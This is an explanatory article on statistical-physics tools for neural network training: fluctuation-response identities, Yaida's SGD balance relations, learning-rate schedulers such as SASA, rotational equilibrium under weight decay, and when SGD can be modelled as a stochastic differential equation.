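# Linear response and fluctuation theory as tools for understanding neural network training

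## What fluctuations and responses mean for a network in training

Linear response theory is the part of statistical physics that describes how noisy systems respond to weak pushes. Its best-known result relates how much a system fluctuates when left alone to how far its average shifts under a weak push, so we can calculate the shift from the fluctuations without pushing the system. The idea began with Einstein's account of Brownian motion, the jitter of a small grain in water, and reached its general form through Onsager and Kubo. *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (Marini Bettolo Marconi, Puglisi and colleagues, 2008) reviews this history at length.

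A neural network in training is also a noisy system, and over the past decade or so researchers have asked whether its fluctuations also predict how it responds to changes. The interest is partly practical. Training a large model twice, with and without some change to its data, is expensive, and a formula that predicted the effect of the change from one model's fluctuations would make the second run unnecessary. But the best-known theorems relating fluctuations to responses apply to systems in thermal equilibrium, and a network in training need not be in equilibrium, so the choice of theorem matters a lot.

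### Weights, loss and gradient noise

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of adjustable numbers, its weights, of which a large model has billions. Let w stand for the whole list. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network does on its n training examples, on average, when its weights are w. Training means lowering L, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer picks a small random subset of the examples, a mini-batch B, works out the slope of the loss on that subset alone, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

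w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L_B(w(t))

Here ∇L_B is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The average of ∇L_B over all possible mini-batches equals the gradient of the full loss. The gradient from any single mini-batch differs from this average by some amount, and the gradient noise covariance is the matrix that describes this scatter. The covariance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. The noise is a by-product of using mini-batches to save computation.

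The noise continues after the network stops improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five standard image classifiers, already trained on the photo collection ImageNet, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. Performance had converged, but the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and their distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. The weights are in a stationary state if the probability of finding them in any given region stays constant while they move. The growing distance suggests that the weights may not have reached such a state, because in a stationary state of limited extent the distance would level off.

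### The Boltzmann distribution and the Bayesian posterior

Physicists describe a system in equilibrium with the Boltzmann distribution. If H(w) is the energy of configuration w and β is the inverse temperature, the probability of w is proportional to exp(−βH(w)). Configurations with lower energy are more likely, especially at low temperatures.

Bayesian statistics arrives at the same form by another road. Suppose the loss is the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to its training examples, as it is for language models. Then exp(−nL(w)) is the probability of the whole dataset given w, and Bayes's rule yields a posterior distribution over weights:

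p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) π(w)

The factor π(w) is the prior, or how plausible each w was before seeing any data. When β = 1, the full distribution is the ordinary posterior, and other values of β make the data count for more or less. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), a primer from the research organisation Timaeus, matches the weights to a magnet's configuration, the loss to its energy, and a change in the mix of training data to an external magnetic field.

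This posterior is defined differently from the distribution of weights that SGD visits. It depends on the data, the prior and β, but not on the learning rate or the batch size. Researchers disagree about whether SGD samples from anything like it.

### Why a response equals a covariance

An observable is any number computed from the weights, such as a single weight or the loss on one test question. Take a system with energy H and push it by changing the energy to H − hF, where F is some observable and h is a small number. If F is a single weight, the push tilts the landscape towards larger values of that weight. The average of another observable φ under the push is

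⟨φ⟩ₕ = ∫ φ exp(−β(H − hF)) dw ÷ ∫ exp(−β(H − hF)) dw

The susceptibility is the derivative of this average with respect to h, taken at h = 0. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor βF. The numerator therefore changes at the rate β⟨φF⟩ relative to the denominator, and the denominator changes at the relative rate β⟨F⟩. The quotient rule combines the two:

d⟨φ⟩/dh = β⟨φF⟩ − β⟨φ⟩⟨F⟩ = β Cov(φ, F)

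The left side is the response to a push, and the right side is a covariance in the unpushed system. The push raises the probability of configurations with high F, so if φ also tends to be high in those configurations, its average goes up. The argument still holds with a prior, which enters both integrals as a factor. For a posterior, L replaces H and nβ replaces β. Physicists use a version of the formula to calculate the heat capacity of a body from the variance of its energy, as Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues show.

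The identity is easy to check with a single weight. Let L = a·w²/2 with curvature a = 4, let nβ = 100, and let the prior be flat. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−200w²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(100 × 4) = 0.0025. Subtracting h·w from the loss gives 2w² − hw, which has its minimum at w = h/4. The posterior is now centered there with the same variance, so its mean shifts by 0.25 per unit of h. The identity gives the same shift, since nβ times the variance is 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25.

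The susceptibility is exact as a derivative, but it captures only the first-order response and can poorly predict the effect of a finite push. In the same example, the covariance of w² with w is zero by symmetry, so the susceptibility of w² is zero. Yet a push of h = 0.1 raises the average of w² from 0.0025 to about 0.0031, an increase of a quarter.

In machine learning the push is usually a change in the data. Replacing a fraction h of the training distribution with another distribution changes the loss from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The response is −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL), with a minus sign because this push adds to the loss. (Elliott and Murfet divide by nβ in their definition of susceptibility, so factors differ between authors.) The response to giving more weight to a single training example i, with loss ℓᵢ, is −β Cov(φ, ℓᵢ). Statisticians derived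 this last formula independently and call it local case sensitivity. It holds for any posterior, even if the model cannot represent the truth, and does not require a large dataset.

Elliott and Murfet use the Ising model to show what such covariances can reveal. The model is a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They built a wall down the middle of a 20 × 20 grid, left a gap of one site, and chose one spin in the left half as a probe. From 20,000 samples at each temperature, they computed the covariance of the probe with the total magnetization of each half. At an inverse temperature of about 0.35, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times that with the right half, enough to tell which side the probe was on without seeing the grid. Near the critical value of 0.44, where correlations stretch across the whole grid,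 the ratio fell towards 1 and the covariances barely revealed the wall. They hope to find the working parts of a neural network in the same way, and the choice of temperature will presumably matter there too.

### Sampling around one trained network

The full posterior spreads over every network that fits the data. Researchers usually want to study one particular network, so they use a localized posterior, which is concentrated near the trained weights w₀. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the usual formula, p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²), where a larger γ keeps the distribution closer to w₀. The extra term acts as a Gaussian prior centred on w₀, so the fluctuation–response identity still holds exactly. However, the variance and response depend on γ. In the one-weight example with w₀ = 0, setting γ = 100 lowers the variance from 0.0025 to 0.002 and the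 response from 0.25 to 0.2. In a direction along which the loss is completely flat, the variance is 1/γ, so it depends only on the researcher's choice of γ.

To estimate averages over this distribution, researchers draw samples from it, most often by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), introduced in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011). In its localized form each step is w(t+1) = w(t) − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(w(t)) + γ(w(t) − w₀)] + ξ(t), an SGD step plus added Gaussian noise ξ of variance ε in every direction. The mini-batch noise has variance proportional to ε², so at small ε the added noise is much larger, and Welling and Teh argued that the samples converge to the posterior as the step size shrinks towards zero. In practice people fix ε and stop early. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025)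 reports eight chains of 4,000 steps each, the first 2,500 discarded, with nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005. Under this update rule, such a chain can settle in the steep directions but explores very little of the flat ones. In a flat direction the localized posterior has a standard deviation of 10, but 4,000 steps of the added noise move a weight only about 0.45 from its starting point.

### Correlations and responses at two times

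The identity describes a single distribution and does not involve time. To study behavior over time, physicists use two functions of two times. Let O be an observable with its mean subtracted. The correlation function C(t, t′) is the average of O(t)·O(t′) over many runs, and it shows how long a fluctuation persists. The response function R(t, t′) is the change in the average of O at time t per unit of a brief push at the earlier time t′. Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, apply both to SGD. Their correlation function is the product of a weight's values at t and t′, averaged over all the weights. For the push, they add a small term −h·w to the loss at time t′, separately for each weight.

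The dynamic fluctuation–dissipation theorem (FDT) connects the two functions. For t later than t′,

R(t, t′) = (1/T) ∂C(t, t′)/∂t′

where T is the temperature. The shift that a push causes fades in the same way as a fluctuation that arose by itself. Cugliandolo (2011), in *The effective temperature*, states the conditions for a classical system. The dynamics must either follow Newton's laws or be random with detailed balance, and the system must have come to equilibrium with its surroundings. Detailed balance means that every transition happens as often as its reverse, so that a film of the system would look statistically the same if one ran it backwards.

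The one-weight example obeys the theorem if the weight moves downhill in continuous time under steady random kicks at temperature T = 1/(nβ) = 0.01. Its correlation function is then 0.0025·exp(−4(t − t′)). Differentiating with respect to t′ gives 0.01·exp(−4(t − t′)), and dividing by T gives R = exp(−4(t − t′)). Solving the equation of motion with the push included gives the same result. Adding up the effects of a push that has always been on gives 0.25, the same static response as before.

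Experimenters usually hold the push on and plot the accumulated response against the correlation. In equilibrium the points fall on a straight line of slope −1/T, and if any observable departs from that line, the system is out of equilibrium. SGD has no thermostat to fix T beforehand, so Mignacco and Urbani use the slope in the stationary state to define an effective temperature.

There are good reasons to doubt that SGD meets the conditions. If the gradient noise had the same strength in every direction and at every w, and the steps were small, the weights would settle into a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy. Real gradient noise is uneven across directions and changes with the weights, and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, conclude that the dynamics need not have an equilibrium description. Kunin and colleagues distinguish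 two ways a distribution can stay constant. Either no probability flows anywhere, which is detailed balance, or it flows steadily in closed loops. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that uneven noise and flat directions could produce such loops, with the weights oscillating around critical points of the loss.

Fluctuations still determine responses in that case, but by a less useful formula. Baiesi and Maes (2012), in *An update on nonequilibrium linear response*, review it. For a constant push on a weight w, with noise of constant strength, the response of O is

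R(t, t′) = −⟨[∂ log p/∂w](t′) · O(t)⟩

where p is the stationary probability density. In equilibrium log p is just −H/T plus a constant, and the dynamic FDT follows. Outside equilibrium one needs log p itself, which is usually unknown. People put in a guess, typically a Gaussian, and then the prediction is only as good as the guess.

### Three kinds of statement and what can refute them

Work on neural networks uses the phrase "fluctuation–dissipation" for three kinds of statement whose assumptions differ a good deal.

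| Statement | Formula | Where it holds | What a clear mismatch refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation–response identity | d⟨φ⟩/dh = nβ Cov(φ, F) | Any Boltzmann distribution or posterior, by algebra | That the samples came from that distribution, that the push was small, or that a retrained network follows the posterior average |
| Stationarity relation | ⟨O(w)⟩ = ⟨O(w − η∇L_B(w))⟩ | Any SGD process whose distribution has stopped changing | That the process was stationary |
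| Dynamic FDT | R = (1/T) ∂C/∂t′ | Equilibrium with detailed balance | That the process was in equilibrium |

The fluctuation–response identity is a mathematical result, like the quotient rule, so no experiment can refute it. Experiments can test whether it applies, and when measurements disagree with it, the sampler is an obvious possible cause. In Elliott and Murfet's Ising grid, for example, the measured covariances collapsed below the critical temperature, although the true ones are large, because the sampling program had got stuck among configurations with most spins pointing one way.

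The worry is more serious for neural networks. The existing proofs that SGLD samples the whole posterior correctly assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that standard versions of this condition fail even for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them and whose loss is a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers. The paper instead tests samplers on these networks, because their local learning coefficient, a measure of how many directions in weight space the data constrain, can be calculated and compared with a sampler's estimate. Five samplers, tried on models of up to about 100 million weights, did extract real local information, and a variant of SGLD that rescales the step for each weight did best. No theory explains why this works. The result is decent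 evidence for trusting local samples, but it comes from the one family of networks in which the answer is known, and applying it to transformers assumes that they behave similarly.

Even with a perfect sampler, the identity predicts how an average over a distribution moves, whereas retraining on changed data produces a single network at the point SGD reaches. If the prediction disagrees with the retrained network, the covariance may be right and the posterior may be a bad model of training.

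Stationarity relations assume much less about the process. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, starts from the fact that if a step leaves the distribution of weights unchanged, it also leaves the average of every observable unchanged. The noise need not be Gaussian, the loss need not be bowl-shaped, and probability may flow in loops. Setting O = w in the formula shows that the average gradient is zero. The relation does not involve a push or a response, despite the paper's title. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) derives relations of this family for SGD and for AdamW, an optimizer widely used for language models, and assumes neither detailed balance nor a unique stationary distribution.

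The assumption of stationarity can fail. If nothing restrains the weights, the standard classification loss makes them drift towards infinity for as long as training lasts, so no stationary state exists. Yaida cautions that the relations are necessary but not sufficient for stationarity, so training can satisfy them without being stationary.

The dynamic FDT makes the strongest claim about training itself. SGD has no known temperature, so a measured slope alone cannot contradict the theorem, but the data do contradict it if the line is not straight or if two observables give different slopes. Training can also move between obeying the theorem and violating it. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, calculate that linear regression under SGD obeys the theorem when it has fewer parameters than training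 examples and violates it when it has more.

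## Balance relations that hold when SGD settles, and learning rates set by them

Yaida's balance relations all follow from the stationarity relation, which holds for any observable O once the distribution of the weights has settled:

⟨O(w)⟩ = ⟨O(w − η∇L_B(w))⟩

The brackets on the right denote an average over the stationary distribution and the random choice of mini-batch. Yaida calls this the master equation. Each choice of O gives a different relation, and two are useful in practice.

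### The two relations

For the first relation, take O = |w|², the squared length of the weight vector. After a step it becomes

|w − η∇L_B|² = |w|² − 2η w·∇L_B + η²|∇L_B|²

On averaging, the |w|² terms cancel and the mini-batch gradient in the middle term becomes the full gradient, which leaves

⟨w·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|∇L_B|²⟩

The left side measures how strongly the loss pulls the weights towards the origin, and the right side measures how strongly the noisy finite steps push them away. Because the average gradient is zero, the relation also holds with w replaced by w − c for any fixed point c. Near a quadratic minimum, setting c to the minimum makes the left side twice the excess loss, so the loss averages about (η/4)⟨|∇L_B|²⟩ above its minimum. Cutting the learning rate shrinks this gap, which is why it helps once progress has stalled.

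The second relation comes from setting O = L and expanding in η. To leading order,

⟨|∇L|²⟩ ≈ (η/2)⟨∇L_B·H∇L_B⟩

where H is the curvature matrix. The right side picks out the curvature along the directions in which mini-batch gradients point. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is constant, a plot of the left side against η is close to a straight line through the origin at small η, and its slope measures this curvature. A clear bend means that one of the two assumptions has failed.

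### One weight, worked exactly

Let L = aw²/2, and let each mini-batch gradient be aw + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance s². A step takes w to (1 − ηa)w − ηξ. The stationary variance V must therefore satisfy V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²s², which gives

V = ηs²/(a(2 − ηa))

For a = 1, s² = 1 and η = 0.1, V is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.0526. The left side of the first relation, aV, is therefore also 0.0526. The right side is η/2 = 0.05 times the mean squared mini-batch gradient, a²V + s² = 1.0526, which gives 0.0526. Replacing the mean squared mini-batch gradient with the noise variance s² alone would give 0.05, and the two sides would not match.

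The usual continuous-time approximation, ηs²/(2a), also gives 0.05. Its 5% error is harmless here, but the error grows quickly with η. At η = 1 the exact variance is 1 and the approximation gives 0.5. At η = 1.9 the exact variance is 19 and the approximation gives 0.95. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the exact formula for many weights, with and without momentum (a running average of past gradients). The derivation requires a quadratic loss but not Gaussian noise. Yaida's more general objection to the continuous-time treatment matters for attempts to interpret the learning rate as a temperature.

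### Tests on two small classifiers

Yaida tested the relations on two networks. One had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained by plain SGD on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. The other was a small convolutional network trained with momentum on the 50,000 colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Both used batches of 100 and a penalty on large weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, the running averages of the two sides of the first relation converged to each other within 100 passes through the data. They converged again when Yaida continued training at lower rates, but the lower the rate, the longer this took.

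The second relation gave more information about the loss. On MNIST, the mean squared gradient was proportional to η below about 0.01, as expected for a quadratic loss. On CIFAR-10, the plot was still curved at η = 0.001. Theories that assume a quadratic loss and constant noise therefore fail for this small network except at very low learning rates.

The first relation is easier to satisfy than it looks. The expansion of |w|² is an identity that holds at every step, stationary or not. Summing it over N steps shows that the average gap between the two sides equals the fall in |w|² over those steps, divided by 2ηN. For plain SGD, checking the first relation therefore amounts to checking that the length of the weight vector has stopped changing, and the weights can still travel a long way without changing length. Length is measured from the origin, so the result depends in practice on which origin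 is chosen. The ImageNet networks of Kunin and colleagues kept moving away from their starting point, so a test centred there would have shown a gap.

### Cutting the learning rate when the two sides agree

Yaida used the first relation to schedule the learning rate. At the end of each pass through the data, the program averages both sides of the relation over the latter half of the steps since the last learning-rate cut. If the averages agree within 1%, it lowers the learning rate by 10% and restarts the averages. On both datasets, this method eventually reached accuracies comparable to those of a preset schedule that cut the rate tenfold every 100 passes, and it beat AMSGrad, an adaptive optimizer, with default settings.

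A fixed 1% threshold does not account for the noise in the averages. Lang, Zhang and Xiao (2019), in *Using Statistics to Automate Stochastic Optimization*, replaced the threshold with a statistical test in a method called SASA. SASA cuts the rate only when an 80% confidence interval for the gap lies within 2% of the size of the right side. Successive steps are strongly correlated, which makes the textbook variance formula very inaccurate, so SASA estimates the variance from the averages of long blocks of steps. The test improved training when noise was high. With batches of four images, only one of five runs under Yaida's threshold reached a training loss on the same scale as the other runs.

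With the same default settings throughout, SASA matched hand-tuned schedules for an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the WikiText-2 language-modelling task, it was competitive with schedules that used held-out data to decide when to cut the learning rate. SASA took its starting rate and the size of each cut from the best hand-tuned run, so it was not fully automatic. The size of the cuts mattered little, because SASA cut more often when each cut was smaller.

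*Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Lang and colleagues, 2020) simplified the condition to ⟨w·d⟩ = (η/2)⟨|d|²⟩, where d is the direction in which the optimizer steps. This form applies to any optimizer with fixed settings. The paper's method, SASA+, also reverses the earlier default by cutting the learning rate unless the data show that training has not yet settled. A minimum sample size guards against cuts triggered only by a short or noisy sample. The paper also added an automatic warm-up. From starting rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the combined method raised the rate to about 1.0 each time, then cut it twice and matched the hand-tuned result.

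Zhang and colleagues also tried a test based on whether the training loss was still falling, but it cut the learning rate too readily after the first drop and ended with worse accuracy. An older test, proposed by Georg Pflug in 1983, checks whether successive gradients point in opposing directions. *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that this test detects stationarity poorly even on quadratic losses. In *Principles of Statistical Inference in Online Problems* (2022), SASA+ greatly improved the statistical efficiency of a method outside deep learning, logistic regression on streaming data. Language-model training, however, typically follows a preset schedule, which *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) describes as a warm-up followed by a cosine-shaped decline.

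### Weight decay and rotational equilibrium

The first relation has proved more useful for weights whose length does not affect the loss. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. If such a layer directly follows a weight matrix, doubling the matrix leaves the output unchanged, so the loss depends only on the matrix's direction. The gradient g is then perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras every SGD step makes w longer. Weight decay counteracts this by multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is a small coefficient. For plain SGD this is equivalent to adding λ|w|²/2 to the loss.

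With this penalty included, the left side of the first relation becomes λ⟨|w|²⟩, since the original loss contributes nothing. The right side becomes (η/2)(⟨|g|²⟩ + λ²⟨|w|²⟩), and its last term is negligible. The typical step relative to the length of the weights is therefore

η|g|/|w| ≈ √(2ηλ)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001 this is 0.0045, so each step turns the weights by about a quarter of a degree, whatever the task or the layer. (Physicists have also described this balance with gas laws.)

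*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) derived the same balance and tested it with these settings by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The layers started with different ratios of gradient to weight, but the ratios soon converged to the predicted value and stayed there. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already proved, under stated assumptions, that the length of the weights and the angle they turn per step converge exponentially fast, and had confirmed this on ImageNet and the object-recognition dataset MSCOCO.

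AdamW needs a separate derivation because it divides each gradient component by its recent typical size and averages over past steps. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, assumed that noise dominates the gradient, so the weights perform a random walk. The length of a vector of C weights then settles near √(ηC/(2λ)), and the relative step near √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), where β₁ sets the amount of momentum. For the common choice β₁ = 0.9, the relative step is about 0.23·√(2ηλ). At constant learning rates, the prediction held very well for every scale-invariant layer of ResNet-50 (under SGD with momentum) and of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 modified to make each neuron scale-invariant. It was often close for ordinary transformers too, although they are only roughly scale-invariant.

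They also tested whether this equilibrium explains the benefit of weight decay. They removed the decay, held the length of each weight vector fixed and set its average rotation to the predicted value.

| Task | AdamW | AdamW without decay | Fixed length and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (accuracy) | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| OpenWebText, GPT-2 124M (loss, lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
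| German–English translation (BLEU score) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 |

The failure on translation occurred because decay in that baseline was too weak for the weights to reach equilibrium during training, so forcing them into equilibrium made them rotate far too slowly. Light tuning of λ brought the score back to 34.7. This is fairly strong evidence because the experiment set the rotation directly instead of only observing it.

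The theory also predicts that η and λ affect the relative step only through their product, as *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) notes. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared an AdamW run with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 to one with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The loss curves nearly coincided, and the weight matrices they tracked were about twice as long in the second run, as predicted. However, Kosson and colleagues found that the accuracy of a small image classifier varied considerably at a constant product, because biases do not decay and move at a speed set by η alone, and because the early phase of training differs.

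*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) challenges the geometric account, in which the perpendicular part of each update lengthens the weights and decay shortens them. If that account were right, removing the lengthening should have mattered. But when Chou removed the perpendicular part's contribution to weight length while training a vision transformer with AdamW, weight lengths stayed similar and accuracy was 77.15% against 77.45%. Chou keeps the formula for the equilibrium length but derives it from the assumption that updates become independent of the weights.

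Momentum probably explains much of this result. In the random-walk equations of Wen and colleagues, with β₁ = 0.9, about one nineteenth of the growth in squared length comes from the size of the individual steps. The rest comes from each step's overlap with the similar steps just before it, which Chou's procedure preserves. By the same arithmetic, pure noise with this much momentum would cause about 95% of weight growth to come from updates aligned with the weights. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a share of 88–94% early in the training of a 70-million-parameter language model and interprets the alignment as the learning signal, but the percentage alone cannot distinguish signal from noise.

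### Where training never settles

When nothing restrains the weights, the drift caused by the standard classification loss also keeps the scheduler from working. For a single weight with L = log(1 + e^(−w)), the slope is negative at every w. Once w is positive, w·∇L is therefore negative, while the right side of the first relation is always positive. The two sides are then never equal, so the scheduler never cuts the learning rate. Lang and colleagues used weight decay in every experiment for this reason, but noted that it does not guarantee a stationary state.

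Language-model pretraining violates the assumption in a different way. The model usually sees each text once, the loss is still falling when training ends, and the schedule changes η at nearly every step. Seeing fresh text does help the balance of lengths because, as Defazio points out, noise then keeps the gradients from shrinking towards zero. Under AdamW the squared length of the weights relaxes over roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 1,250 steps for the settings of Wen and colleagues. It can therefore settle while the direction of the weights is still improving, so a scheduler based on the first relation could cut the learning rate much too early.

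Towards the end of training, even the length of the weights falls out of balance. As η falls, the equilibrium length shrinks and the relaxation time grows, so the weights lag behind equilibrium. Defazio attributed the familiar rise in gradient norm near the end of long runs to this changing equilibrium. In a 120-million-parameter language model, the norm more than doubled. He proposed scaling λ in proportion to η, which keeps the equilibrium length fixed. Over 200 billion tokens, this largely removed the rise and lowered the loss, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

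Apte applied the same rule to Muon, an optimizer that gives each matrix update a standard size, in models of up to 932 million parameters. The largest model reached the ordinary run's best validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Wen and colleagues fixed the lengths outright. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more text to match Muon with fixed lengths and about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary decay.

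These gains are weaker evidence for the theory than the measured rotations. At equilibrium, the relative step scales as √η with ordinary weight decay and as η with scaled decay. The corrected runs therefore also slow down more sharply at the end of training, which could account for some of the improvement.

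## Learning rate as a temperature, from batch size to language-model pretraining

Yaida's first relation implies that a network settled near a quadratic minimum has a loss about (η/4)⟨|∇L_B|²⟩ above its value at the minimum. Close to the minimum, most of that squared gradient is mini-batch noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size B, so the excess loss is roughly proportional to η/B. A physical system near the bottom of an energy well has an average excess energy proportional to its temperature, so many researchers treat η/B as the temperature of SGD. If they are right, raising the batch size should cool the network just as well as lowering the learning rate.

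### From mini-batch noise to a temperature

One SGD step consists of a downhill move −η∇L and a random kick with mean zero. If Σ is the covariance of the gradient across single training examples, the kick has covariance η²Σ/B. Now measure time by τ, the number of steps multiplied by η, so that the downhill drift per unit of τ does not depend on η. One unit of τ contains 1/η steps, and independent kicks add their variances, so together they contribute (1/η)(η²Σ/B) = (η/B)Σ. Suppose the kicks are Gaussian and the steps are so small that the slope and the noise barely change between them. Then SGD should behave like the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

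dw = −∇L dτ + √(η/B) Σ^(1/2) dW

where dW is an increment of Brownian motion.

A particle in a heat bath at temperature T obeys dw = −∇L dτ + √(2T) dW, and its distribution settles into the Boltzmann form exp(−L/T). The two equations agree if Σ is the same at every w and in every direction. Σ is then s² times the identity matrix, and the temperature is T = ηs²/(2B).

The SDE requires only small steps and roughly Gaussian noise. The Boltzmann distribution also requires the noise covariance Σ to be constant and equal in all directions, which is why the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) limits the temperature to special cases such as approximately isotropic noise. Whatever the form of Σ, η and B enter the SDE only as the ratio η/B, so two runs with the same ratio should follow statistically identical paths in τ, even if neither has a temperature. Experiments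 that trade η against B therefore test the SDE, but they are weak evidence for thermal equilibrium.

### Trading the learning rate against the batch size

The linear scaling rule multiplies both η and B by k. Each step then covers k times as much τ and uses k times as many examples, so the loss should follow the same curve as a function of examples seen, with 1/k as many steps. The rule is useful in practice because many processors can share the work of a large batch. Alex Krizhevsky had earlier proposed multiplying η by √k instead, which keeps the covariance of a single step fixed but does not account for the smaller number of steps.

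Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, compared the rules by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with five runs per setting.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Rule | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | Baseline | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Linear | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | Square root | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | Unchanged | 41.67% |

The linear rule needed a warm-up in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first five passes through the data. Without it, the error was 24.84%. After the warm-up, the training curves for the two batch sizes nearly matched, and training took one hour on 256 processors instead of 29 hours on eight. The error began to rise beyond a batch of about 8,000 images, and training diverged beyond about 65,000.

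Goyal and colleagues justified the rule without mentioning noise. They argued that if the gradient hardly changes over k small steps, one step k times as long on the combined batch ends up in nearly the same place. Their result therefore cannot show that noise matters.

Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, argued that lowering the learning rate works like simulated annealing, in which one slowly cools a system so that it settles in a good state. If so, raising B at constant η should work too. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with one schedule that cut η fivefold at three points and another that multiplied B by five at the same points. The loss curves were almost identical when plotted against passes through the data. The loss also fell sharply when the batch grew, although neither η nor the loss function had changed,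 so gradient noise must have been keeping the loss higher.

The falling learning rate gave 94.3% accuracy after about 80,000 steps, and the growing batch gave 94.4% after about 29,000. Starting with η and B both five times larger gave 94.5% in under 6,500 steps. Also raising the momentum coefficient m from 0.9 to 0.98 reduced the number of steps to under 2,500. Accuracy fell to 93.3%, although Smith and colleagues had scaled B to keep the predicted noise, proportional to η/(B(1 − m)), the same. They suggest that with so much momentum, the running average of gradients adapts too slowly. On ImageNet, two runs with a falling rate reached 78.7% and 77.8%, and two in which a larger batch replaced the first cut in learning rate reached 78.1% and 76.8%. This slight drop is similar to the variation between runs.

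### When the stochastic differential equation is valid

Yaida objects that SGD does not become an SDE in any limit. Over one unit of τ, the gradient noise adds up to a covariance of ηΣ/B, which vanishes as η goes to zero, leaving noiseless gradient flow. Keeping the noise would require shrinking B along with η, eventually below a single example. People who use the SDE send η to zero in one place and keep it finite in another.

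Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, nevertheless proved that the SDE approximates SGD in a weak sense: over a fixed stretch of τ, the average of any smooth observable differs between the two by at most a constant times η. This does not contradict Yaida, because the noise in their SDE also depends on η and vanishes with it. But at small η the noise changes such averages only by an amount of order η, so the noiseless flow also approximates SGD with an error of order η. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) likewise notes that the noiseless equation can be the simplest formally valid model of SGD. The theorem also leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not establish how large the error can be at the learning rates people use in practice.

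Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a way to measure that error. At each step, their algorithm SVAG draws two mini-batches and combines their gradients with weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2, which are about 1.37 and −0.37 for l = 2. The weights add up to one, so the average gradient stays the same, but their squares add up to l, so the noise covariance grows l-fold. SVAG then takes l times as many steps at a learning rate of η/l, which restores the original noise per unit of τ. As l grows, SVAG provably converges to the SDE with its noise intact. Since l = 1 is ordinary SGD, one can increase l and see whether the training curve changes.

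For a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with B = 128 and η = 0.8, the curves hardly changed up to l = 32. With B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, the same ratio of η to B, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD, and the linear scaling rule also failed. As the batch grew, SGD got worse while the SDE continued to do well, so the size of the steps caused the failure. The single weight from the previous section behaves similarly. Starting from η = 0.1, increasing both η and B tenfold raises its exact stationary variance from 0.053 to 0.1, though the SDE gives 0.05 in both cases. At η = 2, no stationary variance exists for any batch size.

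Li and colleagues also derived a limit on the linear rule for networks with normalization layers and weight decay. Let N be the total variance of the mini-batch gradient in the stationary state, and G the mean squared length of the full gradient. From one run with a small batch, they predicted that the rule would fail if B and η were multiplied by more than about 2N/G. For three image classifiers, this was close to the point where test error began to rise. The condition also clarifies a more specific objection of Yaida's, that the SDE uses the variance of the gradients where the exact relations use their mean square. The two differ by G, so the error is small when G is much smaller than N.

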